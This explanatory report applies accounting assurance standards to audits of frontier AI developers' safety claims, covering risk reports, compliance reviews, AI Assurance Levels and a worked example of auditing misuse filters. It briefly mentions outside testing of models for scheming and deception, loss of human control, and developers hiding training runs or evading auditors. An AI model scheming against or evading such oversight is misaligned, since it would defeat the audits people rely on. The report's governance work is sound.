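# Assurance reports and audit opinions on the safety of frontier AI systems

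## What is an assurance report, and what could it say about a frontier AI system?

An assurance report is a signed statement in which an independent party tells readers how far they can rely on a claim and what evidence supports that conclusion. The most familiar example is the auditor's opinion on a company's annual accounts. Managers prepare the accounts, an outside accountant checks them against accounting rules, and investors, who can't inspect the ledgers themselves, use the accountant's opinion to decide how far to trust the figures. Accountants sign similar reports on greenhouse gas emissions, internal controls and compliance with laws. Researchers and legislators now ask whether such a report could cover the safety of frontier AI systems, and what it would mean for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models ("developers" from here on).

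Suppose a developer publishes a document stating that the catastrophic risk from its newest model is low. An insurer wants to use that statement to price a policy, but no one outside the company can see the test logs, so the insurer asks an outsider whether it can rely on the document. Something close to this has already happened. According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that risk is low. If that summary is right, an insurer still wouldn't know whether to rely on the report, because agreeing with its conclusion is different from vouching for the report itself. Assurance standards exist in large part to make the outsider state which of the two they are doing.

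A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A risk report is the developer's written assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models, with its reasons. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's policy has the company write a risk report every three to six months, setting out threat models, evidence, mitigations and reviews of past decisions, and the company aims to work towards public outside review of these reports. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Unlike a risk report, which can conclude that the risk is high, a safety case argues only that the system is acceptably safe, and it fails if the argument does not hold.

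### The five roles

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets the international rules for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Its publisher, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), writes standards for professional accountants, but others may use this one if they meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as the accountants' own. The standard distinguishes five roles.

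| Role | What the party does | In the case of a developer's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The developer, which trains and controls the model |
| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and produces a result | Usually the developer's safety staff, sometimes an outside testing firm |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms of the work with the auditor | The developer, a regulator or a large customer |
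| Practitioner (here, the auditor) | Gathers evidence and signs a conclusion | An independent firm or nonprofit |
| Intended users | Make decisions on the basis of the result | Regulators, customers, insurers, investors |

One organisation can hold several roles. A developer that writes its own risk report and hires its own auditor is the responsible party, the measurer and the engaging party. It can also be one of the intended users, but not the only one. The auditor cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) sketches a different arrangement, in which a specialist technical firm does the measuring and a regulator or corporate client both commissions the audit and relies on it. That would probably change what the auditor examines, since the engaging party helps to set the terms.

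Intended users are the hardest party to identify. ICAEW's *three party relationship*, guidance from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, warns that a company may post an assurance report on its website, where people who had no part in the engagement can misread its purpose. The IAASB lets the auditor limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant and common interests, but for catastrophic AI risk it is not obvious who those stakeholders are. An insurer and a biosecurity official need different information from the same report, and an omission that is trivial to one could change the other's decision.

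### Subject matter, criteria, evidence and conclusion

Besides the parties, an assurance engagement needs a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. The standard uses the term "underlying subject matter" for what is being judged, which here is the model, its safeguards and the staff who run them. Judging these against the criteria produces the "subject matter information", which here is the statement that the risk is low.

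Most of the difficulty is in the criteria. They must be relevant to the decisions readers face and complete enough to include anything likely to change those decisions. They must also be neutral, understandable and reliable, which under the standard means that different auditors applying them in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. The word "low" on its own is too vague because it doesn't specify a comparison, a period or which safeguards are running.

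The developer could repair its claim by citing its safety framework, which at least contains published thresholds. But the company under examination wrote those thresholds and can change them. The IAASB permits criteria of this kind, but they require more work from the auditor. They also lack the presumption of suitability that criteria from law or recognised expert bodies normally have, and they are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its readers.

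A published threshold can still fall short on reliability, as a developing dispute over Anthropic's framework shows. The framework contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read it alongside the framework, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks the company would give its own account of where it stood against the policy (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If two informed parties with much the same data can disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, it needs more work before an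 auditor can use it.

Auditors have some experience with this problem at scale from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. Brown recounts that the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000. Auditors could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because almost no criteria existed and each firm had to invent its own. Brown writes for BABL AI, an audit firm that lobbied for the Commission's choice, which makes his conclusion that the framework held up less credible than his admission that the technical side was unready.

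Evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. The IAASB generally prefers outside sources to the company's own, direct observation to inference, and documents to recollection. The auditor has to weigh evidence that contradicts the claim as well as evidence that supports it. An auditor of an AI system will often need technical specialists to help weigh the evidence, but must check their competence and objectivity and remains solely responsible for the conclusion. Amendments from the IAASB (2026) on the use of outside experts apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

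An assurance report names the criteria, describes the auditor's work and any significant limits of the measurement, and gives the conclusion. If the claim does not meet the criteria or the evidence is insufficient, the auditor issues a modified opinion, which may be qualified, adverse or a disclaimer.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor can sign a clean conclusion on a claim that is materially wrong. The IAASB calls the chance of this "engagement risk" and generally splits it into three parts: the claim was prone to error from the start, the company's own controls failed to catch the error, and the auditor's procedures missed it too. The auditor directly influences only the last part. The auditor has to do more work to reach the same level of confidence when claims are error-prone and internal controls are new, as one would expect in AI safety.

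In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively. For an AI developer, this could read: "In our opinion, the developer's statement that it complied with its safety framework is, in all material respects, fairly stated." In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, perhaps relying more on interviews and comparisons of figures than on tests of controls, and accepts a higher risk of error. The auditor then states the conclusion negatively: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer's statement is not fairly stated."

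Neither reasonable nor limited assurance can be translated into a percentage. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty because auditors test samples, controls have inherent limits and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance ranges from barely more than inconsequential to just below reasonable. Readers can learn little from that label without a description of the work, so the auditor must include one and must also state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have provided.

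The standard mostly rules out using limited assurance to get around the thin evidence and immature methods in frontier AI. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and the test of what is material is the same. An auditor who cannot find enough evidence for a reasonable assurance conclusion is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. The IAASB adds that a wrong conclusion can have consequences so great that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to readers, and catastrophic risk seems to be the clearest example. The standard does allow an auditor to give separate conclusions, at different levels of assurance, on separate parts of a claim.

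### Attesting to a claim or assessing the system directly

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor does the measuring, and the auditor tests whether the result is free from material misstatement. A developer's risk report fits this arrangement. The developer is responsible for the claim and the auditor for the opinion on it, so readers can hold both to account. The drawback is that the auditor starts from the developer's framing of the question.

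In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject matter and reports the result. This frees the auditor from the developer's framing, but no separate party has checked the measurement. The standard's detailed requirements are written for attestation engagements, so an auditor has to adapt them for direct ones. A developer cannot turn a direct engagement into an attestation by endorsing the auditor's figures afterwards.

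METR's November 2026 investigation is closer to the direct form. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes how Anthropic invited METR in, gave it internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it model access and tokens. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was both the responsible party and the engaging party, while METR both measured and judged. METR did not work under an assurance standard, and readers cannot retrace all of its reasoning. In the statement ETV Bharat carried, McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

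### Tests, audits, certificates and permissions

Public discussion often mixes these terms up. ACCA and EY's *AI assessments*, a paper by an accountants' body and one of the largest accounting firms, observes that policy texts at times use "assurance", "audit", "certification" and "verification" interchangeably, and that "audit" sometimes even covers investigative journalism. Both organisations stand to gain from a market for such work, but the observation is easy to confirm. Accountants use the words more strictly. Under the IAASB's accompanying framework, practitioners whose work is not an assurance engagement should avoid inappropriate use of "assurance", "audit" or "review".

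A test measures something about a model, such as how often it completes a hacking task or refuses a dangerous request. Someone still has to decide what that finding implies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against judging overall risk from one component alone. Risk also depends on computing hardware and on how the company governs itself, and a model can do harm inside the company without being publicly released.

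An auditor considers test results, records, interviews and the company's claims, then judges whether the claims are accurate or whether the company meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues propose a frontier audit that combines both arrangements described above. The auditor would verify the developer's claims and also evaluate its systems and practices directly. They would grade such audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor accepts without checking.

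A certificate attests that an organisation or product conforms to a fixed standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard AI companies invoke most often, covers the management system: policies, roles, risk processes and documentation. Brown notes that a company could have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, which uses the accounting firm KPMG's audit approach, likewise notes that the companion standard for auditors of these management systems does not cover individual AI systems. Both sources come from people who sell the alternative to certification, but this point follows from the scope of the standards.

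Permission to deploy a system comes from someone with the authority to give it, who weighs the benefits, the alternatives and how much risk is tolerable. An auditor's opinion settles none of these questions. At Anthropic, according to thezvi's account of its policy, the chief executive and the board are among those who can veto big capability advances. They could hold back a model whose risk report received a clean opinion or, unless a law prevented it, release one whose report received an adverse opinion. Brundage and colleagues state that auditing complements internal safety work and regulation but does not replace either.

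### Three claims an auditor might support

The sentence "catastrophic risk from our model is low" could lead to quite different engagements, depending on what the auditor agrees to examine.

The most modest conclusion a report could reach is that the developer followed its own procedures. The criteria are the text of the safety framework, and the evidence is records of past events, such as test records, approval minutes and access logs. Auditors are used to this kind of checking, and it was the part of their Digital Services Act work that went well. The value of the conclusion depends on what the framework requires. thezvi reads version 3 of Anthropic's policy as a plan that the company can change at any time and that contains few binding commitments. An auditor could find full compliance with such a document, but readers would learn little about risk.

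Concluding that the risk report is fairly stated requires more work. The auditor must check that the figures match the underlying tests, that the developer left out no result that would have changed a reader's mind, and that the evidence supports the word "low". Omissions count as misstatements under ISAE 3000. Part of the report is also a prediction, for which less objective evidence can be expected under the standard. Financial forecasts offer a precedent. The auditor concludes that the company prepared the forecast properly on stated criteria, but does not promise that it will come true. An auditor of a risk report would need equivalent criteria for what a proper report contains. A developer can admit to high risk, or to large gaps in knowledge, in a report that is still fairly stated.

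A conclusion that the system is safe claims much more than a conclusion that a risk report is fair. A fair report can list dangers that nobody has tested for, but a conclusion that the system is safe has to hold despite those dangers. It also requires an agreed level of acceptable risk, which no auditor can set alone, and it covers what the system and its users will do later. Under the IAASB's framework, conclusions about a process ordinarily cover only the period examined, not whether the process will keep working afterwards. Model outputs also vary from run to run, and Brown concedes that the profession has not settled how many runs make a sufficient sample or how this variation affects materiality.

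The claims are ordered by how much an auditor would have to establish, but establishing one does not necessarily establish the others. A developer can follow every procedure and still publish a misleading risk report, and a system may turn out to be harmless even though its developer skipped half the tests. Under ISAE 3000, if suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the auditor can report on that aspect alone. For example, the auditor could report that a named safeguard blocked a stated share of attacks in a stated test. The report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the system as a whole.

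## What forms can independent assurance of frontier AI safety take?

Most of the outside work that developers commission is model testing. Apollo Research, for example, tests models for scheming and deception, and the firm Irregular tests whether they can carry out cyberattacks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outsiders were checking how developers govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Several forms of assurance could fill that gap. They differ in what the outsider examines, against which criteria and over what period, and those choices limit what readers can conclude.

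### Reviews of what the developer has written

An external reviewer of a risk report compares the developer's conclusions with the evidence behind them, as METR did with Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. No agreed criteria exist for what a risk report should contain, so the reviewer mostly asks whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results support the conclusion. The review covers the models and safeguards in the report as they were when the developer wrote it. Readers get the reviewer's judgement and any reservations, but usually see less of the evidence than the reviewer did.

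The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, describes this kind of work as "confirmation". The reviewer can rerun the developer's tests, which is most useful when a model has come in just under a dangerous-capability threshold. Rerunning them requires a near-identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and the results may still differ because models don't answer the same way every time. The reviewer can instead study how the tests were designed. A quiz on pathogens, for instance, may measure general knowledge of microbiology and be weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Studying the design requires less access, but the reviewer will miss any mistakes staff made while running the tests.

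In both cases the reviewer works within the developer's approach. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts this with "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders choose their own methods, and suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold. But that requires first establishing how far the model is from the threshold, which is one of the things a reviewer should check.

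In a compliance review, a third party checks whether the developer did what its safety framework requires. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. A compliance reviewer can take the criteria from the framework itself, but an adequacy reviewer has to find them elsewhere. A compliance review could cover a past year or a single release decision, and readers would learn whether the company complied and perhaps where it fell short. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews. A developer with a weak framework could easily pass a compliance review, so readers would want an adequacy review as well.

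A safety case reviewer follows an argument from its evidence to its conclusion, which might be that a model cannot meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. The reviewer checks the supporting test results, looks for unstated assumptions and asks under what conditions the claim holds. The criteria are sound reasoning and the level of risk that the developer or a regulator has declared acceptable. The resulting judgement on the argument applies only while the stated conditions hold. The Frontier Model Forum favours repeated rounds of feedback between reviewer and developer. This probably produces better safety cases, but the reviewer then judges an argument they helped to improve, which accountants would treat as a threat to independence.

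### Certificates, controls reports and agreed checks

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system (IEC, 2023). Sensiba's *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, a guide from an accounting firm, describes a two-stage certification audit. The certifier first reads the policies and procedures, checks that the organisation understands the requirements and reports any gaps. It then checks whether staff follow the system in practice. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Outsiders often see little more than the certificate and its stated scope.

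A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. IEC (2025) classes their work as third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body decides whether an organisation meets fixed requirements. ISO (2025) says auditors of AI management systems need specialised knowledge, so ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies. It was published in July 2025, after Anthropic (2025) had announced its accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January.

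A SOC 2 report comes closer to an ordinary audit opinion. US accountants issue these reports on service providers, such as cloud companies. Management describes its system and asserts that the description is accurate and the controls suitable, according to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to Blanco and Best's written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans. The accountant then gives an opinion on those assertions, using published criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

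SOC 2 reports come in two types. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a guide from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, explains that a type 1 report covers the design and implementation of controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually 6 to 18 months, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Readers of a type 1 report would learn that the filter was suitably designed and in place on 1 March. A type 2 report would also show them whether it kept working until September, including any lapses the auditor found, such as a week when an engineer had switched it off.

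Anthropic lists both types among the credentials for its commercial products, alongside ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 27001, an information security standard. None of these credentials covers whether a model could help build a weapon. An accountant could use the SOC 2 format to report on that risk, but would need new criteria for controls on dangerous capabilities.

Only people with enough knowledge of the system, such as customers, business partners and some regulators, may use a SOC 2 report. Management can also leave a supplier's controls out of the description. An AI developer, for example, might leave out those of the cloud company that stores its model weights. SOC for Cybersecurity, a related report described in the appendix to Blanco and Best's statement, may suit AI safety better. It normally covers an organisation's whole cybersecurity programme, and the general public may use it. Management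 is responsible for every control in the programme, including those that suppliers operate. However, the report's listed contents do not include the auditor's individual tests and results.

Readers who need only facts can use an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the client and the accountant settle in advance which checks the accountant will run, and the accountant reports the result of each. An insurer might want the accountant to send 500 dangerous prompts to the live product and count the refusals, or to compare the dates on 20 test records with the release date. The findings cover only those checks on those dates. The accountant gives no opinion, so the IAASB does not count this work as assurance. It could still be useful while criteria for AI safety remain immature, because the accountant doesn't have to decide what "low risk" means. But the accountant has no duty to look beyond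 the agreed list, so whoever writes the list has a lot of power.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Their proposal covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art and focuses on developers that keep their model weights private. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that his institute wants to encourage such audits and run pilots without becoming an auditor in the usual sense. He therefore has less commercial interest in these audits than an audit firm would, but he is still an advocate for them.

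Auditors would cover at least four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or work on biological weapons.
- Unintended system behaviour, from an agent that deletes critical files to a loss of human control.
- Information security, including theft of model weights and sabotage of AI systems.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on AI, AI-induced psychosis and the facilitation of self-harm.

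Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the policies of seven large developers and found that the policies fully covered only information security. An auditor who took the criteria from a developer's safety framework alone could therefore miss part of the other three categories. Brundage and colleagues also checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is reassuring about familiar harms, but past incidents are weak evidence about catastrophes that have not happened yet. The list deliberately leaves out structural risks, such as people losing skills as they rely on AI.

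The argument for auditing the whole organisation is that it helps avoid what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor judges a company by an unrepresentative part of it. An auditor might examine the flagship product while a riskier internal model runs with broader permissions. Staff might add a tool or relax a filter after the audit, which would change how the system behaves even though the model stays the same. Components that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm inside an agent that chains many actions together. A company can also protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

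Auditors would examine hardware and governance as well as the models. Unexplained computing use, for example, could reveal a training run that nobody had told them about.

The criteria would come from the developer's own policies, the law and industry practice. Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted, sufficiently detailed set exists, so an auditor of the whole company faces the same problem as the reviewer of a risk report, but over a much larger area. The full audit report would set out the scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, and outside readers would get a redacted or summarised version. Developers could fix problems before publication, which is good for safety, but readers may learn little about how the company behaved before the audit unless the auditor discloses the fixes.

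### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who spends three weeks with one model can't support the same conclusions as a team that has watched the company for years. Brundage and colleagues use AI Assurance Levels to express this difference.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, "limited" | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states, including that it has disclosed its systems and training runs |
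| AAL-2, "moderate" | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; safety cases, decision records, samples of test logs; interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, "high" | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
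| AAL-4, "very high" | Continuous | Full access to the organisation; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new evasion technique or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor could find dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, but would probably miss a gap between the company's documents and its practice. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one in use, which should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. Auditors probably wouldn't detect hidden training runs until AAL-3, when they can account for the company's major uses of computing power. AAL-4 uses methods from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement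 on AI safety.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps those within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately, AAL-3 at least very difficult, and AAL-4 infeasible then. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought that, with significant investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

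One weakness of the AAL scale is that each level combines the audit's duration, access and methods with the auditor's independence. A team with AAL-2 access but only three weeks to use it doesn't clearly belong at AAL-1 or AAL-2. A list of what the auditor accepted without checking would be more useful to readers than the grade alone.

### Why an AAL differs from limited or reasonable assurance

The label "limited assurance" for AAL-1 can be confused with the accountants' term. Accountants use "limited" and "reasonable" assurance to describe how far the auditor has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion about a particular claim, whereas an AAL describes how much of the company the auditor has examined and what the auditor has assumed about its honesty. Brundage and colleagues note that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

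Suppose a developer claims that it ran every biological-weapons test in its framework before releasing a model. The criteria are clear and the records are few, so an accountant could perhaps reach reasonable assurance within a few weeks if the records were reliable. The same work would rank low as an AAL audit because it covers a single release and reveals little about the company. An AAL-3 auditor, after years of full access, might instead have to give an opinion on the claim that "catastrophic risk is low". If nobody has defined "low", the claim lacks suitable criteria, and under ISAE 3000 the auditor could give neither reasonable nor limited assurance on it.

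The AAL a reader needs also depends on how much they distrust the developer. Someone who thinks the developer might make honest mistakes could be content with AAL-2, but Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. An auditor could usefully state both the AAL of the engagement and the level of assurance for each conclusion.

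### What internal audit could add

An internal audit function checks a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. Listed companies and financial firms commonly have one. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers use internal audit at three levels. Model-level audits would test whether dangerous-capability evaluations reflect what the model can do, and system-level audits would test whether monitoring catches misuse and access controls protect the weights. At the governance level, auditors would check who can approve a release and whether concerns reach the board. Governance checks are cheap but may not reflect the state of the technical systems. For example, Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited.

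Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about models go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. They therefore propose reviewing governance about once a year, using automated checks for fast-changing system controls and carrying out six-to-eight-week reviews when something unexpected happens. They reason mostly from other industries and report no results from a developer that has tried this approach.

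The main advantage of internal auditors is access. They work inside the company's security perimeter, so they can examine material that would be dangerous to share, and they are still there months later to check whether managers fixed a problem. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary.

Internal audit can be very useful to a board, but an insurer can't rely on it in the same way. The auditors usually work for the company whose claim they are checking, and outsiders may never see their findings. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that critics may see internal audit as "marking one's own homework", and Brundage and colleagues consider it not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. Outsourcing the audit only partly helps, because the provider still reports to the company's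 board and may want to sell the company other services.

Gomez and colleagues propose that internal auditors give only limited assurance if they cannot get technical access. Under ISAE 3000, an outside auditor engaged to give reasonable assurance cannot switch to limited assurance for that reason. However, the outside auditor can use the internal auditors' work as evidence after checking their competence and objectivity, so a strong internal audit function would probably make an outside opinion cheaper.

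### Which form supports which claim

None of these forms supports an unconditional statement that a system is safe. A safety case review comes closest, but only for a stated use under stated conditions. A whole-company audit would catch more of the ways a safety case can fail, but it would still need an agreed level of acceptable risk.

| Form | Did the developer follow its procedures? | Is the risk report fairly stated? | Is the system safe? |
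|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report review | Only where the report relies on them | Yes, given criteria for a fair report | No, though the reviewer may give a view on the level of risk |
| Compliance review | Yes, for the safety framework | Only for statements about compliance | No |
| Safety case review | Only where the argument relies on them | Only where the report uses the same argument | Partly, for a stated use and conditions |
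| Whole-company audit | Yes, in more depth at higher AALs | Yes, if the report is in scope | Partly, given an agreed level of acceptable risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Only for the management system | No | No |
| SOC 2-style report | Yes, for the controls in scope: design at a date (type 1), operation over a period (type 2) | No, the opinion covers management's description of its system and controls | No |
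| Agreed-upon procedures | Findings on the chosen checks, no opinion | Findings on the chosen figures, no opinion | No |
| Internal audit | Yes, for the board | Useful as a check before publication | No |

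## How would an audit opinion on frontier AI safety be structured?

A hypothetical developer sells one model, Model M, through three products: a chat app, a coding agent, and an API that lets other companies' software call the model. To guard against misuse, one filter screens each request before it reaches the model, and another screens the answer before the user sees it. The developer states publicly that "from 1 January to 30 June 2026, our misuse safeguards screened all traffic to Model M". In those six months, users sent 9 billion requests, 60% through the API, 30% through the chat app and 10% through the coding agent. An insurer wants to rely on the statement, so the developer hires an auditor to give reasonable assurance on it.

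### The parts of the report

The IAASB lists what every assurance report must contain but leaves the layout open. The title must identify the document as an independent assurance report, so that readers don't confuse it with reports by people who follow looser ethical rules.

The auditor ordinarily addresses the report to whoever engaged them, here the developer's board, but could add the insurer. If the criteria serve a specific purpose, the auditor has to warn that the results may not suit another. For example, a report on filter coverage would be of little use to a hospital that wants to know how often the model gives wrong medical advice. The auditor can also restrict who may use the report, but omitting that restriction doesn't by itself make the auditor legally responsible to every reader.

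An audit opinion on AI safety will probably need to describe its subject in far more detail than a financial audit opinion does. "Model M" is a product name, and the developer could retrain the model several times without changing the name. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to specify the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, safety configuration and deployment pathway. In the example, the report could include a digital fingerprint of the model's weights file, the version and blocking threshold of each filter, the model's standing instructions, the coding agent's tools and the three products. If the developer replaced the weights in April, the report should list both versions with their dates. It should also list exclusions, such as use by the developer's own staff, and give the reason for each.

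As with a type 2 SOC 2 report, the auditor needs evidence for the whole period, which here means six months of records. The IAASB notes that assurance is generally harder to obtain for a period than for a single point in time.

The criteria have to define "screened", "all" and "traffic". The developer might define a request as screened if both filters returned verdicts and the product applied them before the user saw an answer. Traffic might mean every request from outside the company. Because no recognised body issued these definitions, the report may need to explain why the auditor considers them suitable. It isn't enough for the developer to claim "substantial compliance" with them, because the IAASB rejects that phrase as imprecise and potentially misleading.

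The report then sets out each side's responsibilities, which are the same as in any attestation engagement. The auditor also asks the developer to confirm in a signed letter that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. This letter is necessary but cannot replace other evidence, so a written statement from the head of safety that the filters never failed would not make up for missing logs.

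The summary of work describes how the auditor reached the conclusion, without overstating it. In this case the auditor might compare the number of requests that reached the servers with the number of filter verdicts, hour by hour, and then check every change to the filters' settings. Readers need this detail because some methods would miss obvious failures. With steady traffic, a random sample of 3,000 requests would have only about a 7% chance of including any request from an 11-minute outage on the API, but the hourly comparison should find the outage.

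In the section on inherent limitations, the auditor would explain that the developer's statement covers only whether the filters ran, and that a filter can run on every request and still let harmful ones through. The auditor would also note that the logs come from the developer's own systems, and that six months of working filters doesn't guarantee they will keep working.

The basis for the conclusion can be short when the opinion is clean. When it isn't, the IAASB requires a separate section that describes the problem. For financial audits, its *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, also requires the auditor to put a figure on a misstated amount if practicable. If the company left out a required disclosure, the auditor must generally supply it, unless the law forbids this or it isn't practicable. An auditor of misuse filters would need a further exception, because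 publishing the prompts that got past a filter would help attackers.

The auditor should state the conclusion in one sentence, identifying the statement and whether it holds. Brundage and colleagues give a looser example, intended only as an illustration, in which the auditor agrees with the company that the risk from its models is currently low. The word "agree" leaves it unclear whether the auditor is also vouching for the company's report. Recommendations and other findings belong elsewhere in the report, with wording that makes clear they don't change the conclusion. The auditor may also offer a badge or symbol, but only if the written report is readily available with it.

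The auditor cannot date the report before obtaining all the evidence, including evidence that the developer's leaders have taken responsibility for the statement. If the report is dated 15 September, the insurer would know that the auditor had considered events up to that day, even though the statement stops at 30 June. The firm, an individual or both can sign the report. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing which found that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings, which is a reason to want a person's name as well as the firm's.

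### Two questions, four opinions

ISA 705 and ISAE 3000 choose among the opinions in the same way. The auditor first asks whether the claim is materially wrong, or whether evidence is missing and the claim could be materially wrong. The auditor then asks whether the effect, or possible effect, is also pervasive. If nothing material is wrong or missing, the opinion is unmodified, which most people call "clean". Otherwise the grid in ISA 705 gives the answer:

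| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Evidence is missing | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An effect is pervasive if it spreads beyond specific parts of the claim, if it is confined to parts that make up, or could make up, a substantial proportion of the whole, or if it concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding. *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), issued by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, keeps these tests, none of which sets a numerical threshold. CPA Ireland, an accountants' body, suggests half or more of an account balance as an example of a substantial proportion, but adds that the choice is entirely up to the auditor's judgement.

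A qualified opinion can come from either row of the grid, and the opinion sentence may differ by only one word. An auditor who has found an error gives a favorable conclusion "except for the effects" of that error, while an auditor who could not get the evidence writes "except for the possible effects". An insurer should treat the two opinions quite differently, because the first means that a filter failed and the second means that nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

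### What counts as material

Financial auditors often set materiality by starting from a percentage of profit and adjusting for the circumstances. No such figure exists for catastrophic risk. If an auditor of the safeguards claim treated anything under 0.1% of traffic as immaterial, almost 9 million out of 9 billion requests could go unscreened, and someone seeking help with a weapon might need only a few hundred. A percentage works reasonably well for money because missing dollars are much alike, but some requests are far more dangerous than others, and attackers will look for the unscreened ones.

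Under the IAASB's general test, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's intended users. The auditor may assume that those users know the subject reasonably well and understand its uncertainties. Besides the size of an error, the auditor considers factors such as the number of people affected, whether the error was deliberate and how serious the consequences of a breach would be. If a company complies with nine provisions of a law and breaks the tenth, the auditor has to consider how important the tenth is. A developer that ran nine of its ten required tests but skipped the one on biological weapons would therefore be unlikely to receive a clean opinion.

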